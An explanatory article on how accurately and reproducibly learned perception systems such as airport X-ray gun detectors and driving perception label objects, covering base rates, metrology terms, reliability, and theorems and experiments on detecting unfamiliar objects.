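# Reliability and reproducibility of learned perception systems that sense the physical world

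## How a perception system turns a sensor reading into a label, and how its accuracy is defined

A learned perception system takes readings from a sensor, such as a camera, radar, microphone or medical scanner, and assigns them a label, such as "pedestrian", "gun" or "tumour". Its central part is a perception model, a program that engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian or a gun looks like. In response to these labels, cars brake for people, airport staff open bags, and radiologists re-examine scans.

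Learned perception systems can be right nearly all the time in tests and still fail on objects or in places the tests left out, often without any sign of error. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because "accuracy" has several meanings. Machine-learning engineers count right and wrong labels, while metrologists, who study measurement, define accuracy and reproducibility in terms developed for instruments like scales and thermometers.

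### From the object to the action

When a rucksack with a handgun in it passes through an airport X-ray scanner, the machine sends X-rays through the bag, and detectors on the far side record how much radiation arrives at each point. Steel stops most of the radiation, while cloth stops almost none. Software corrects the raw readings for noise and for differences between detectors, then assembles an image. The perception model takes this image and returns the label "gun" with a confidence score between 0 and 1, in this example 0.83. The scanner raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that the maker or the airport has chosen. If the threshold is 0.5, the scanner raises an alert for this bag, and an officer opens it.

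The same gun can produce different results because every step from the scan to the officer's decision can vary. The gun may lie flat, showing its outline, or end-on beneath a laptop. X-ray tubes age and detectors drift. A software update may change how the image looks or replace the model. The airport may raise the alarm threshold on a busy morning, and the officer may wave a bag through after twenty false alarms.

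The start of the chain differs for other sensors. A camera collects reflected light, a lidar times the return of laser pulses, a radar uses radio waves, and a microphone picks up sound. Rain, glare, dust and background noise disturb them in different ways. In an automated car, the chain also produces more than a single label. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes a "world model", typically a list of the road users around the car, which the planning software takes as its input. The list can be wrong about an object's state (a car's listed speed is too low), its existence (a pedestrian is missing, or a ghost object appears) or its class (a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist). Simulation can replace only part of the testing, and some real driving is still needed, because computers poorly reproduce how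 sensor hardware interacts with real surroundings.

### Training, testing and the unseen object

Engineers train a classifier on pairs of inputs x and their labels y. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) write the trained classifier as a function y = f(x) whose output is one of K fixed classes. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed during prediction, when the model receives new inputs.

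A model with millions of parameters can fit its training examples almost perfectly by storing their peculiarities, so its score on those examples is a poor measure of its accuracy on new ones. Engineers set aside some of the labelled examples before training and test the model on them afterwards. The weakness of this method is that the held-out images usually come from the same scanners, airports and months as the training images.

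Bilson and colleagues trace the uncertainty of a single label to five sources. The training data contain measurement errors and wrong labels. The input may not determine the class; a pistol barrel seen end-on, for example, can give the same image as a piece of pipe, and no amount of training removes that ambiguity. Engineers choose a kind of model by trying several and keeping the one that scores best, which leaves some doubt about the choice. The model's parameters are estimates that depend on where the optimisation stopped and how well the training examples cover the possible inputs. Finally, each new reading contains noise. The scheme does not cover objects outside the K classes, because it takes the list of classes as given.

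The phrase "unseen object" has two senses. It can mean a new example of a known class, such as a pistol of a make that never appeared in the training data. The correct label, "gun", exists, but the model may not return it. The phrase can also mean a member of a class for which the model has no label. If a model whose only labels are "gun", "knife" and "bottle" is given an image of a hand grenade, any label it returns will be wrong. In a model that outputs class probabilities, these must sum to 1 over the known classes, so the model divides all the probability among those three labels and may well return "bottle" with a score of 0.97. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to flag such inputs as unlike the training data before anyone relies on the label.

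A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the data look different but the correct labels stay the same. For example, an airport might buy a new scanner that produces darker images, in which a pistol should still be labeled a pistol. In a semantic shift, the new data contain objects from classes that were absent from the training data, such as grenades. Testing the model on held-out images from the old scanner, none of which contain grenades, does not measure its accuracy under either shift.

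### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose a scanner examines a million bags, and one in 10,000 holds a gun. The detector flags 99% of the guns and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless bags.

| | Gun in the bag | No gun in the bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions from this table.

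- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (99 + 989,901) / 1,000,000, or 99%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the detector flags: 99 / 100, or 99%.
- Specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves unflagged: 989,901 / 999,900, or 99%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right: 99 / 10,098, or just under 1%.

So the detector is "99% accurate" by three measures, but only about one in a hundred of its alerts is correct. Of these figures, the officer who opens the flagged bags sees only the last. In a lane that handles 2,000 bags a day, the officer would open about twenty harmless bags a day and find a gun about every five days.

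The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the target is among everything the system examines. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

The first product gives the true alerts and the second gives the false ones. Harmless bags outnumber guns 9,999 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags produces far more false alerts than true ones. The same detector has a positive predictive value of 99% if testers put a gun in every second bag, and 50% if they put one in every hundredth. To reach 50% at the airport in the example, the detector would have to cut its false flags from one harmless bag in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. A positive predictive value from a trial is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know how many targets the trial contained.

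Plain accuracy is also misleading when targets are rare. A device with no sensor that never flagged a bag would classify 999,900 of the million bags correctly, for an accuracy of 99.99%, higher than the real detector's.

Sensitivity and specificity do not include the base rate, so they are the better figures to apply at a new site. They still depend on which guns and bags the testers used. Large revolvers on folded shirts will give a higher sensitivity than small pistols among cables and chargers. The number of objects in the test also matters, because 99 hits out of 100 give a less precise estimate of sensitivity than 9,900 out of 10,000.

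Both figures also depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 removes many false alerts but misses more guns, while a threshold of zero flags every bag and so has a sensitivity of 100%. Sensitivity is therefore meaningful only alongside the specificity at the same threshold. Bilson and colleagues compare applying a threshold to a laboratory's check of whether the mercury in a water sample exceeds a permitted limit. The laboratory is given its limit, but choosing a threshold from past data, as people long did to separate cloud from ground in satellite images, adds further uncertainty.

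In an open scene, the table's cell for true negatives stays empty because nobody can count all the places in a street where there is no pedestrian. Specificity therefore has no natural denominator, and testers often report false detections per image or per hour instead. They also need a rule for when a detection counts as correct. A common rule requires the overlap between the model's box and the true box to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A looser rule gives the same model a higher score.

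A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its labels are right. About 80% of the labels scored near 0.8 should be right, for example, and the same agreement should hold at 0.6 and at 0.95. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. At the example airport, this would be true of a model that gave every bag a 0.0001 probability of holding a gun, because it couldn't distinguish bags with guns from bags without them. Calibration also depends on the base rate. When half of the test bags held guns, a score of 0.99 for "gun" might have been right 99 times in 100. If only one bag in 10,000 holds a gun and nothing else has changed, the odds that the label is right fall from 99:1 to 99:9,999, so the same score is right about once in 100 times.

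Even a well-calibrated confidence score does not show how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Bilson and colleagues distinguish confidence, the probability of the most likely class, from uncertainty, which should also account for the other classes. A common measure of uncertainty is the normalised entropy, H = −Σ p_k log_K p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all K classes are equally likely. In a model with three classes, the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give an entropy of 0.61, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.86. Confidence is 0.6 in both cases, so a screen that displays only confidence does not distinguish them.

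### What metrology adds

The table doesn't show whether the scanner would flag the same bag again tomorrow, or whether the scanner in the next lane would. Metrology has terms for this, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value. It also states that accuracy is not a quantity and has no numerical value, so "99% accurate" is not a well-formed statement under this definition.

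ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the standard ISO 5725, divides accuracy into two components that can be expressed as numbers, trueness and precision. Trueness is the closeness between the average of a large number of results and the true value. In practice, an accepted reference value stands in for the true value, and it may be only a consensus among experts. Precision is the closeness of the results to one another. A kitchen scale that always reads 30 grams too much has good precision and poor trueness. The term "trueness" was coined because, according to ISO, some members of the medical and legal professions had philosophical objections to "bias", the term statisticians had long used.

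Precision depends on what stays fixed between measurements. Repeatability is precision when the same operators use the same procedure and equipment in the same place within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when places, operators or equipment change. ISO treats them as the two extremes of precision, with repeatability covering the smallest variation that a method shows and reproducibility the largest.

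Seven weighings of a 2,000-year-old neck ring at the British Museum illustrate the difference. Belz (2021) collected them in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, and they ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams. In 2021 one member of staff weighed the ring twice on a pocket scale (87.47 and 87.37 grams) and twice on a bench scale (88.1 grams both times). Belz expresses the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It was 0.11% for the pocket scale and zero for the bench scale, and these two figures measure repeatability. It was 0.52% over both scales together and 2.6% over all seven weighings. Much of the last figure probably came from a treatment in 1991 that changed the ring itself by removing dirt and corrosion. The bench scale gave identical readings, but they were more than half a gram above those from the pocket scale, and its repeatability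 doesn't show which scale was closer to the ring's true weight.

Belz then applied the same calculation to a program that grades essays by language learners. Five teams made eight attempts to obtain the program's score and got values from 0.680 to 0.732, on a scale that ends at 1. The coefficient of variation was 3.8%. One researcher ran the original code with the same random seed in two computing environments and got 0.680 and 0.722. The program has no sensor, so all of this variation arose in the steps that follow the sensor reading.

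These terms are hard to apply to a device that outputs labels, because labels such as "gun" and "hair dryer" cannot be averaged. The ISO standard covers only results on a continuous scale. JCGM calls a characteristic without magnitude, such as blood group or species, a "nominal property". Under the third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, and the proper word is "examination". Clinical laboratories report blood groups and bacterial species every day, so they needed a vocabulary for this sooner than most. *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences* (Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues, 2018) supplied one. It is the main source for a new chapter of twenty entries in ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition of the VIM, which was out for a vote from April to July 2026. The draft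 keeps the old definition of measurement, though some metrologists would extend the term to labels. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the relevance of uncertainty to AI classification was noted at a workshop in November 2025.

Ideas about measurement precision carry over to labels well enough once counts replace averages. The entry for *examination precision* in IUPAC's standard chemistry glossary compares three systems that each examine something ten times. The first returns category A eight times and two other categories once each. The second returns A six times and spreads the remaining four results over three other categories. The third returns A six times and B four times. The first system has the least spread. Which has the most depends on the formula: it is the second system by entropy and the third by an alternative index. Precision doesn't depend on which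 category is correct, so the first system still has the best precision if the true category is B, even though it is then right at most once in ten.

For yes-or-no results, ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* sets out five methods, all of which start from several laboratories that each test nominally identical samples repeatedly. An example with scanners shows why both several laboratories and repeated tests are useful. Suppose five scanners flag a certain bag every time and five others never flag it. Each scanner has perfect repeatability, so a tester with only one would find no variation, even though reproducibility across the ten is as poor as it can be.

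Testing whether a perception system gives repeatable labels requires sensing the same object again, for example by sending a bag through a scanner a second time. A fixed model that receives the same stored image file twice will normally return the same label, so this does not test the sensor. Testers who repeat the sensing under different conditions can report instability, the share of objects that a model labels correctly in at least one condition and incorrectly in another. Two models with equal accuracy can differ widely in instability. Researchers have also measured instability between ordinary consumer devices.

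Machine learning and metrology use the words "precision" and "calibration" differently. In machine learning, "precision" usually means positive predictive value, so a precision of 98% on a data sheet does not describe how closely repeated readings agree. In metrology, "calibration" means comparing an instrument with a standard of known value, which has little to do with the confidence scores that the word refers to in machine learning.

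### Accuracy of perception and reliability of the system

The measures so far describe labels one at a time, but a car or an aircraft has to keep working for hours. Hoss and colleagues therefore define reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) shows how accuracy and reliability relate in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network of about a hundred layers estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. Accuracy is a property of the network, described by the distribution of its errors. Because the output is a distance, the ISO terms apply without adjustment. The aircraft's reliability is the probability that it stays within a permitted distance of the centreline as it moves.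 An error in one estimate is not necessarily a failure, but it may become one if it exceeds a set bound, or if it passes to later parts of the system and combines with, for example, a crosswind.

A pedestrian detector's accuracy per image does not determine how often it will miss the same person in several successive images. Misses come in runs, because whatever hides a person in one image, such as a dark coat or a low sun, is still there a fraction of a second later. If a detector missed a person in one image out of a hundred and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in ten successive images about once in 10²⁰ cases. The actual rate is much higher and depends on how long the runs last, which accuracy per image does not measure.

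A perception system can be more or less reliable than its learned model, depending on its other components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In one of the designs they include, a separate monitor guards the learned component by checking the environment and the system's health and behaviour. Such a monitor, or a human officer at the end of the chain, can make the system more reliable than its model, provided that the monitor or officer does not fail on the same objects as the model.

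Reliability also presupposes a specification, and perception differs most from brakes or engines in this respect. The established car-safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify every function. Several researchers whom Hoss and colleagues review hold that this is not possible for perception, since no document completely defines "pedestrian" and the nearest thing to a specification is the training set. A manufacturer can, however, specify the operating conditions, which are the places, weather, objects and uses for which a system is approved. In driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain. A claim of reliability holds only within them, and only if the people who wrote them anticipated the objects that the system will meet there.

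## What has been proved about objects a model was not trained on

Learning theory guarantees that a trained model will label new data well if the data come from the same distribution as the training examples. For objects outside that distribution, most known theorems are negative. A common type of neural network can become more confident as its input moves away from everything in the training set. No algorithm can learn to flag every kind of unfamiliar object without some assumption about what those objects look like. The theorems don't rule out detectors that work on particular kinds of object, but researchers disagree about how well existing ones perform.

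### The guarantee for familiar data

The standard theory is that of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the field, describes Valiant's framework as "distribution-free": its guarantees hold for any distribution D of inputs. But the training examples and the later inputs must both come from that same D. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines the error of a trained rule h as the probability that h mislabels an input x from D:

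error(h) = Pr over x from D of [h(x) ≠ correct label of x].

A small example shows how the guarantee arises. Suppose training picks one rule from a list of a million, and the chosen rule labels all 2,000 training examples correctly. If the examples are independent, any given rule with an error rate above 1% has a probability below 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, of labelling them all correctly. Even if all million rules were that bad, the chance that any of them would do so is below 0.2%. The chosen rule therefore has an error rate of at most 1%, unless the training sample was very unlucky.

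Neural networks choose among infinitely many rules, so the theory replaces the number of rules with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, enough examples again guarantee a low error.

The argument works only because the training examples come from D, the distribution on which the error is measured. If D contains no grenades, no training example can show that a rule is wrong about grenades. Inputs that D never produces also don't affect the error, so two rules that agree on guns, knives and bottles have the same error even if they disagree on everything else. Training may return either rule, and engineers have found real models that disagree in this way.

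If a share π of the items a model is given in use belongs to no known class, its total error is (1 − π) × (error on familiar items) + π × (error on unfamiliar items). The theory limits only the error on familiar items. A model that cannot answer "none of these" gets every unfamiliar item wrong. So if it mislabels 1% of familiar items, and one item in twenty is unfamiliar, its total error is about 6%.

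### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common type of network gives high confidence scores to inputs that are far enough from its training data, so a simple threshold on the score would not catch them.

In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, where the probability of class k is exp(logit k) divided by the sum of exp(logit) over all classes.

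As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each pattern of switched-on units corresponds to a flat-sided region of input space. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it, and there are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, for almost any starting image the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

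With two classes and a single measurement x, if the difference between the logits is 2x, the model's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). This gives 0.5 at x = 0, 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, the model's confidence would be higher at x = 5 than at any of them.

Engineers often correct overconfident models by dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence at x = 5 drops to 0.73 but returns to 0.99995 at x = 50. According to Hein and colleagues, neither this correction nor an option to reject uncertain inputs can remove the problem.

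The theorem applies only to some types of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from those examples. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation either, because it bounds the logits. For other networks, they added an extra class, "none of these", whose logit grows with the square of the network's internal values, while the other logits grow only in proportion to them. The extra class therefore always has the highest probability far enough from the training data.

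A second limit is that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and they cannot move arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until their networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values. Four normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. Overconfidence therefore also occurs within the range of real images, though the evidence there is experimental.

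A grenade in an X-ray image is not far from the training data in this sense, because its pixel values are ordinary and most of the picture shows an ordinary bag. Solving the problem of far-away inputs does little for such cases. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence to noise and to slightly altered noise. Its average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but it was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs showing other classes of object. One detector that Rashid and colleagues tested caught every noise image they had scaled up by a factor of 10,000. But when they used it with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 66% of the unfamiliar images in ordinary test sets.

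### Whether any algorithm can learn to flag unfamiliar objects

The failure of confidence scores leaves open whether a cleverer method of out-of-distribution detection could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treated this as a question in PAC theory. In their set-up, an algorithm receives examples of K known classes, which may be called inside examples. It must return a rule h that gives each new input one of the K labels or the label K + 1, meaning "outside". If a share α of the inputs in use comes from outside, the quantity to minimise is the risk

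R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in is the average loss on inside inputs and R_out the average loss on outside ones. In the simplest case each wrong label costs 1, and the risk is just the error rate. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that any available rule can reach as the number of training examples grows. This must hold for every pair of inside and outside distributions under consideration, at a rate that one can state in advance.

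Fang and colleagues proved that learnability requires the following condition for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h).

(Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, a value that rules may approach without reaching.) On the right side, the best rule for inside inputs and the best rule for outside inputs may be different. The equation therefore holds only if a single rule, or a series of ever better ones, can match the performance of both. This condition is needed because the training data contain no outside examples and so no information about α. The rule the algorithm returns must therefore be close to the best whether outside objects are very rare or very common.

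The condition fails when inside and outside inputs overlap. Suppose the known class is "bottle", the outside objects are grenades, and a tenth of each are seen end-on and give the same image. The right-hand side is zero, because a rule that flags everything makes no errors on grenades and a rule that flags nothing makes none on bottles. But if half of the objects are grenades, any single rule must mislabel either the bottles or the grenades that share this image. Its error rate is therefore at least 5%, so the left-hand side is 0.05.

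An impossibility theorem follows from this. If every combination of inside and outside distributions may occur, detection is not learnable for any set of rules H with |φ∘H| > 1, where φ replaces all K known labels with the single label "inside". That is, no algorithm can succeed in general if its rules allow more than one way to divide inputs into inside and outside, which they must for there to be anything to learn.

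Different objects seldom produce identical images, so Fang and colleagues also considered the case where inside and outside inputs never coincide. Detection is still unlearnable whenever the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, each input is flagged by at least one rule, and a rule can accept infinitely many inputs. The first of these conditions, a finite VC dimension, makes ordinary classification learnable.

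The impossibility lapses under several other conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite, inside and outside never coincide, and the network is large enough. Digital images satisfy the first requirement, but a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels already has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, so this offers little practical comfort.
- Only finitely many inside distributions are possible, and for each of them one rule is close to the best on inside inputs and on every outside distribution that may accompany it.
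- The distributions have densities within fixed limits, the set of rules is not too complex, and some available rule makes no errors at all.
- A minimum distance separates inside from outside inputs, as it might for handwritten digits and colour photographs, and the inputs fill a limited space.

Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detection is feasible when objects from outside the training classes resemble the known ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

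*GradPCA* (2025) contains a related theorem with a weaker requirement. For any given detector, there is some outside distribution on which it does no better than guessing. If all the outside objects fall among the inputs the detector accepts, it misses every one of them, and if half of the inputs are outside objects, it is right at most half the time. The theorem does not establish whether such objects turn up at an airport, and much of the argument over these results is about how common the bad cases are.

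Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the earlier theory by Fang and colleagues demands too much. That theory requires uniform learnability, in which one number of training examples, fixed in advance for a given accuracy, is enough for every case. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm still has to stop and return a good rule, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the case.

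| Assumption about inside and outside inputs | Learnable, with a number of examples that depends on the case? | Learnable, with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only if the inside inputs fit in a region of known, limited size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the inside inputs fit in a region of known, limited size |
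| They never coincide, and the inside region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the inside distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When the gap between inside and outside inputs is known, the algorithm draws a ball of that radius around each training example and accepts a new input only if it falls inside one of the balls. No outside object can be that close to a training example, so the algorithm rejects them all. With more examples, the balls cover more of the inside region and false alarms become rarer.

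Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened one of the negative results and disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the only outside input is a single unknown number. New inside numbers will almost never repeat a training example. An algorithm that accepts numbers absent from its training data may therefore accept the outside one, while an algorithm that rejects all such numbers rejects nearly every inside number. In the general case without a gap, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that come from outside. When a tenth of the inputs come from outside, this limit is 9%, while accepting everything gives a risk of 10%.

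Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have helpful properties such as gaps and smooth densities. This is plausible but gives a buyer little assurance, because the positive results require a known gap or a known degree of smoothness. Nobody can measure the gap between the guns in a training set and objects nobody has thought of yet. Where learnability is only non-uniform, a developer also cannot know in advance how many examples are enough.

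### How working detectors score an image

Most detectors compute a score from an ordinary classifier and flag an image if the score is too low. Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's outputs. The simplest uses the confidence score, and others use the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities or an "energy" score that combines all the logits. Feature-based detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before its final layer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer records the average features of each known class and how the features vary together. The detector then scores a new image by its distance from the nearest class average, with less weight on directions in which the training features vary widely.

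Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of inside images accepted against the share of outside images accepted as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random inside image scores higher than a random outside image, with ties counting as half. If three inside images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two outside images score 0.7 and 0.5, the inside image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

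AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar objects at a particular threshold. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.85 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

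*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring formulas cannot fix these detectors. Training a classifier rewards only features that separate the known classes. The classifier's confidence reflects how clearly an image belongs to one known class rather than another, and the distance between features reflects how unusual the image is in those features. Neither measures the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

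In the simplest experiment, a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 labelled those three classes with 95% accuracy. When it was then given pictures of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it gave to real trucks.

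Larger networks also fail. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against three sets of outside images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of inside images. Detectors that used the confidence score missed 66.5% of the outside images on average, and the other confidence-based detectors missed over 60%. This is partly because many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence is reasonable for them. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with outside images, the AUROC was around 0.6.

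Feature-based detectors fail either because the features lack the information needed to tell inside images from outside ones, or because the detector doesn't use that information. To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of labelled inside and outside images, an advantage no real detector has. They reason that if even the oracle confuses two images, the features lack that information. In the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data, the oracle's error (1 − AUROC) was still above 5% on the hardest outside set. This means it ranked more than one in twenty pairs of inside and outside images the wrong way round.

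Li and colleagues call this remainder irreducible, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The oracle draws only a flat boundary through the final features, and a more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers of the network, might do better.

More often the information is present but the detector does not use it. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points, on average, by keeping only the features most useful for detecting a given outside set. They needed the outside images to find those features, and the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar pattern in 19 settings covering documents, text and photographs. Classifiers given labelled outside examples reached AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched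 them.

The same work shows that a detector can score badly because the test is flawed. In a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of only 0.326 on memos, much worse than guessing. Memos were supposed to be the outside class, but the training data had included them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911. On four types of document absent from the retrained models' training data, the plain Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.86 and 0.94. A detector can therefore measure the wrong thing and still be useful, if unfamiliar objects usually have unusual features. Li and colleagues show that they sometimes do not, and that the developer cannot tell from the training data when this will happen.

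Other kinds of detector have related problems. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and disagreement among them can be a warning sign. But uncertainty about which model is right shrinks as the training set grows, and Li and colleagues found that detection then got worse in a similar statistical method. A generative model estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution, but an improbable image can still show something familiar. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training data, but there are 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then about a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a detector based on probability would treat dogs as more foreign than cats, though both are familiar.

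Some developers train detectors of unfamiliar objects without labels, to save the cost of labelling. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proved that such detectors must fail under certain conditions. If an image consists of two independent parts and the training task depends only on the first, a network that keeps no more information than the task requires keeps none about the second, so it cannot detect a new class that differs only in the second part. In one of their examples, a network trained without labels on pictures of faces relied little on the eyebrows and mouth, and could not pick out unfamiliar expressions. Yang and colleagues also show that near-independence is enough to make errors frequent, which matters because real features are seldom fully independent. Real networks also seldom discard everything the task does not require.

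They also explain why published tests can hide the problem. Researchers often take the inside and outside images from different collections, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in style or background unrelated to the objects. Those differences may be absent at an airport, where a known and an unknown object may arrive in the same kind of bag on the same scanner.

### Training on outsiders, broad training and an "other" class

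A detector may fail because its training data contained no outside objects. In outlier exposure, the developer tries to fix this by adding outside images to the training set and training the model to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives one. Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network. Detection improved on most of their outside sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the photographs used as outside images in training. Accuracy on familiar objects also fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, for example in blurred or noisy pictures. A scanner trained this way might be better at flagging grenades but worse at labelling pistols in the darker images of a new machine.

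Li and colleagues concede that broad pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large and varied collection of images, generally improves detection. On the hardest outside set, detection by confidence score missed 83% of the images with a small ImageNet network and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. Using the largest logit instead reduced the DINOv2 model's miss rate to 45%. This weakens the claim that the whole approach is misconceived, since detectors of the same design improve greatly with better features. But some of the gain comes from models having seen the objects in pretraining. In a comparison of 54 models, those whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the outside images came, performed much better. The objects were new to these models only in that the final list of labels omitted them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026),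 a survey of large pretrained models, also concludes that training data still limit such models.

Li and colleagues also concede that an explicit class for "anything else" is the most natural solution, provided that its training examples represent the unfamiliar objects the model will encounter. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but could not accurately classify hamsters and mice as "other", because they are closer to porcupines than to cups.

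Two kinds of outside example are very few, though, and Rashid and colleagues got much better results with 300,000 random images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary "none of these" class cut the share of missed outside images from 51% to 6%, and for CIFAR-100 from 77% to 28%. Their own version, which has the guarantee for far-away inputs, did about equally well, so the improvement came from the outside examples rather than the guarantee. The figures are averages over six sets of outside images, two of which contained only noise, and they don't measure how the networks would handle images chosen to resemble a known class. Still, they are evidence against the view that a "none of these" class works only in rare cases. It works to the extent that the developer can collect examples resembling what the network will encounter.

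A system already in use can supply examples of unfamiliar objects. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that takes unlabelled data from deployment, picks out the items that look least like the known classes, and trains a detector to separate them from the labelled training data. The method has proven limits on its error. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume that the algorithm has no outside data. At an airport, the unlabelled data could be scans of everyday baggage, which would contain many unfamiliar but harmless objects and probably no grenades.

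## How much testing a claimed accuracy requires

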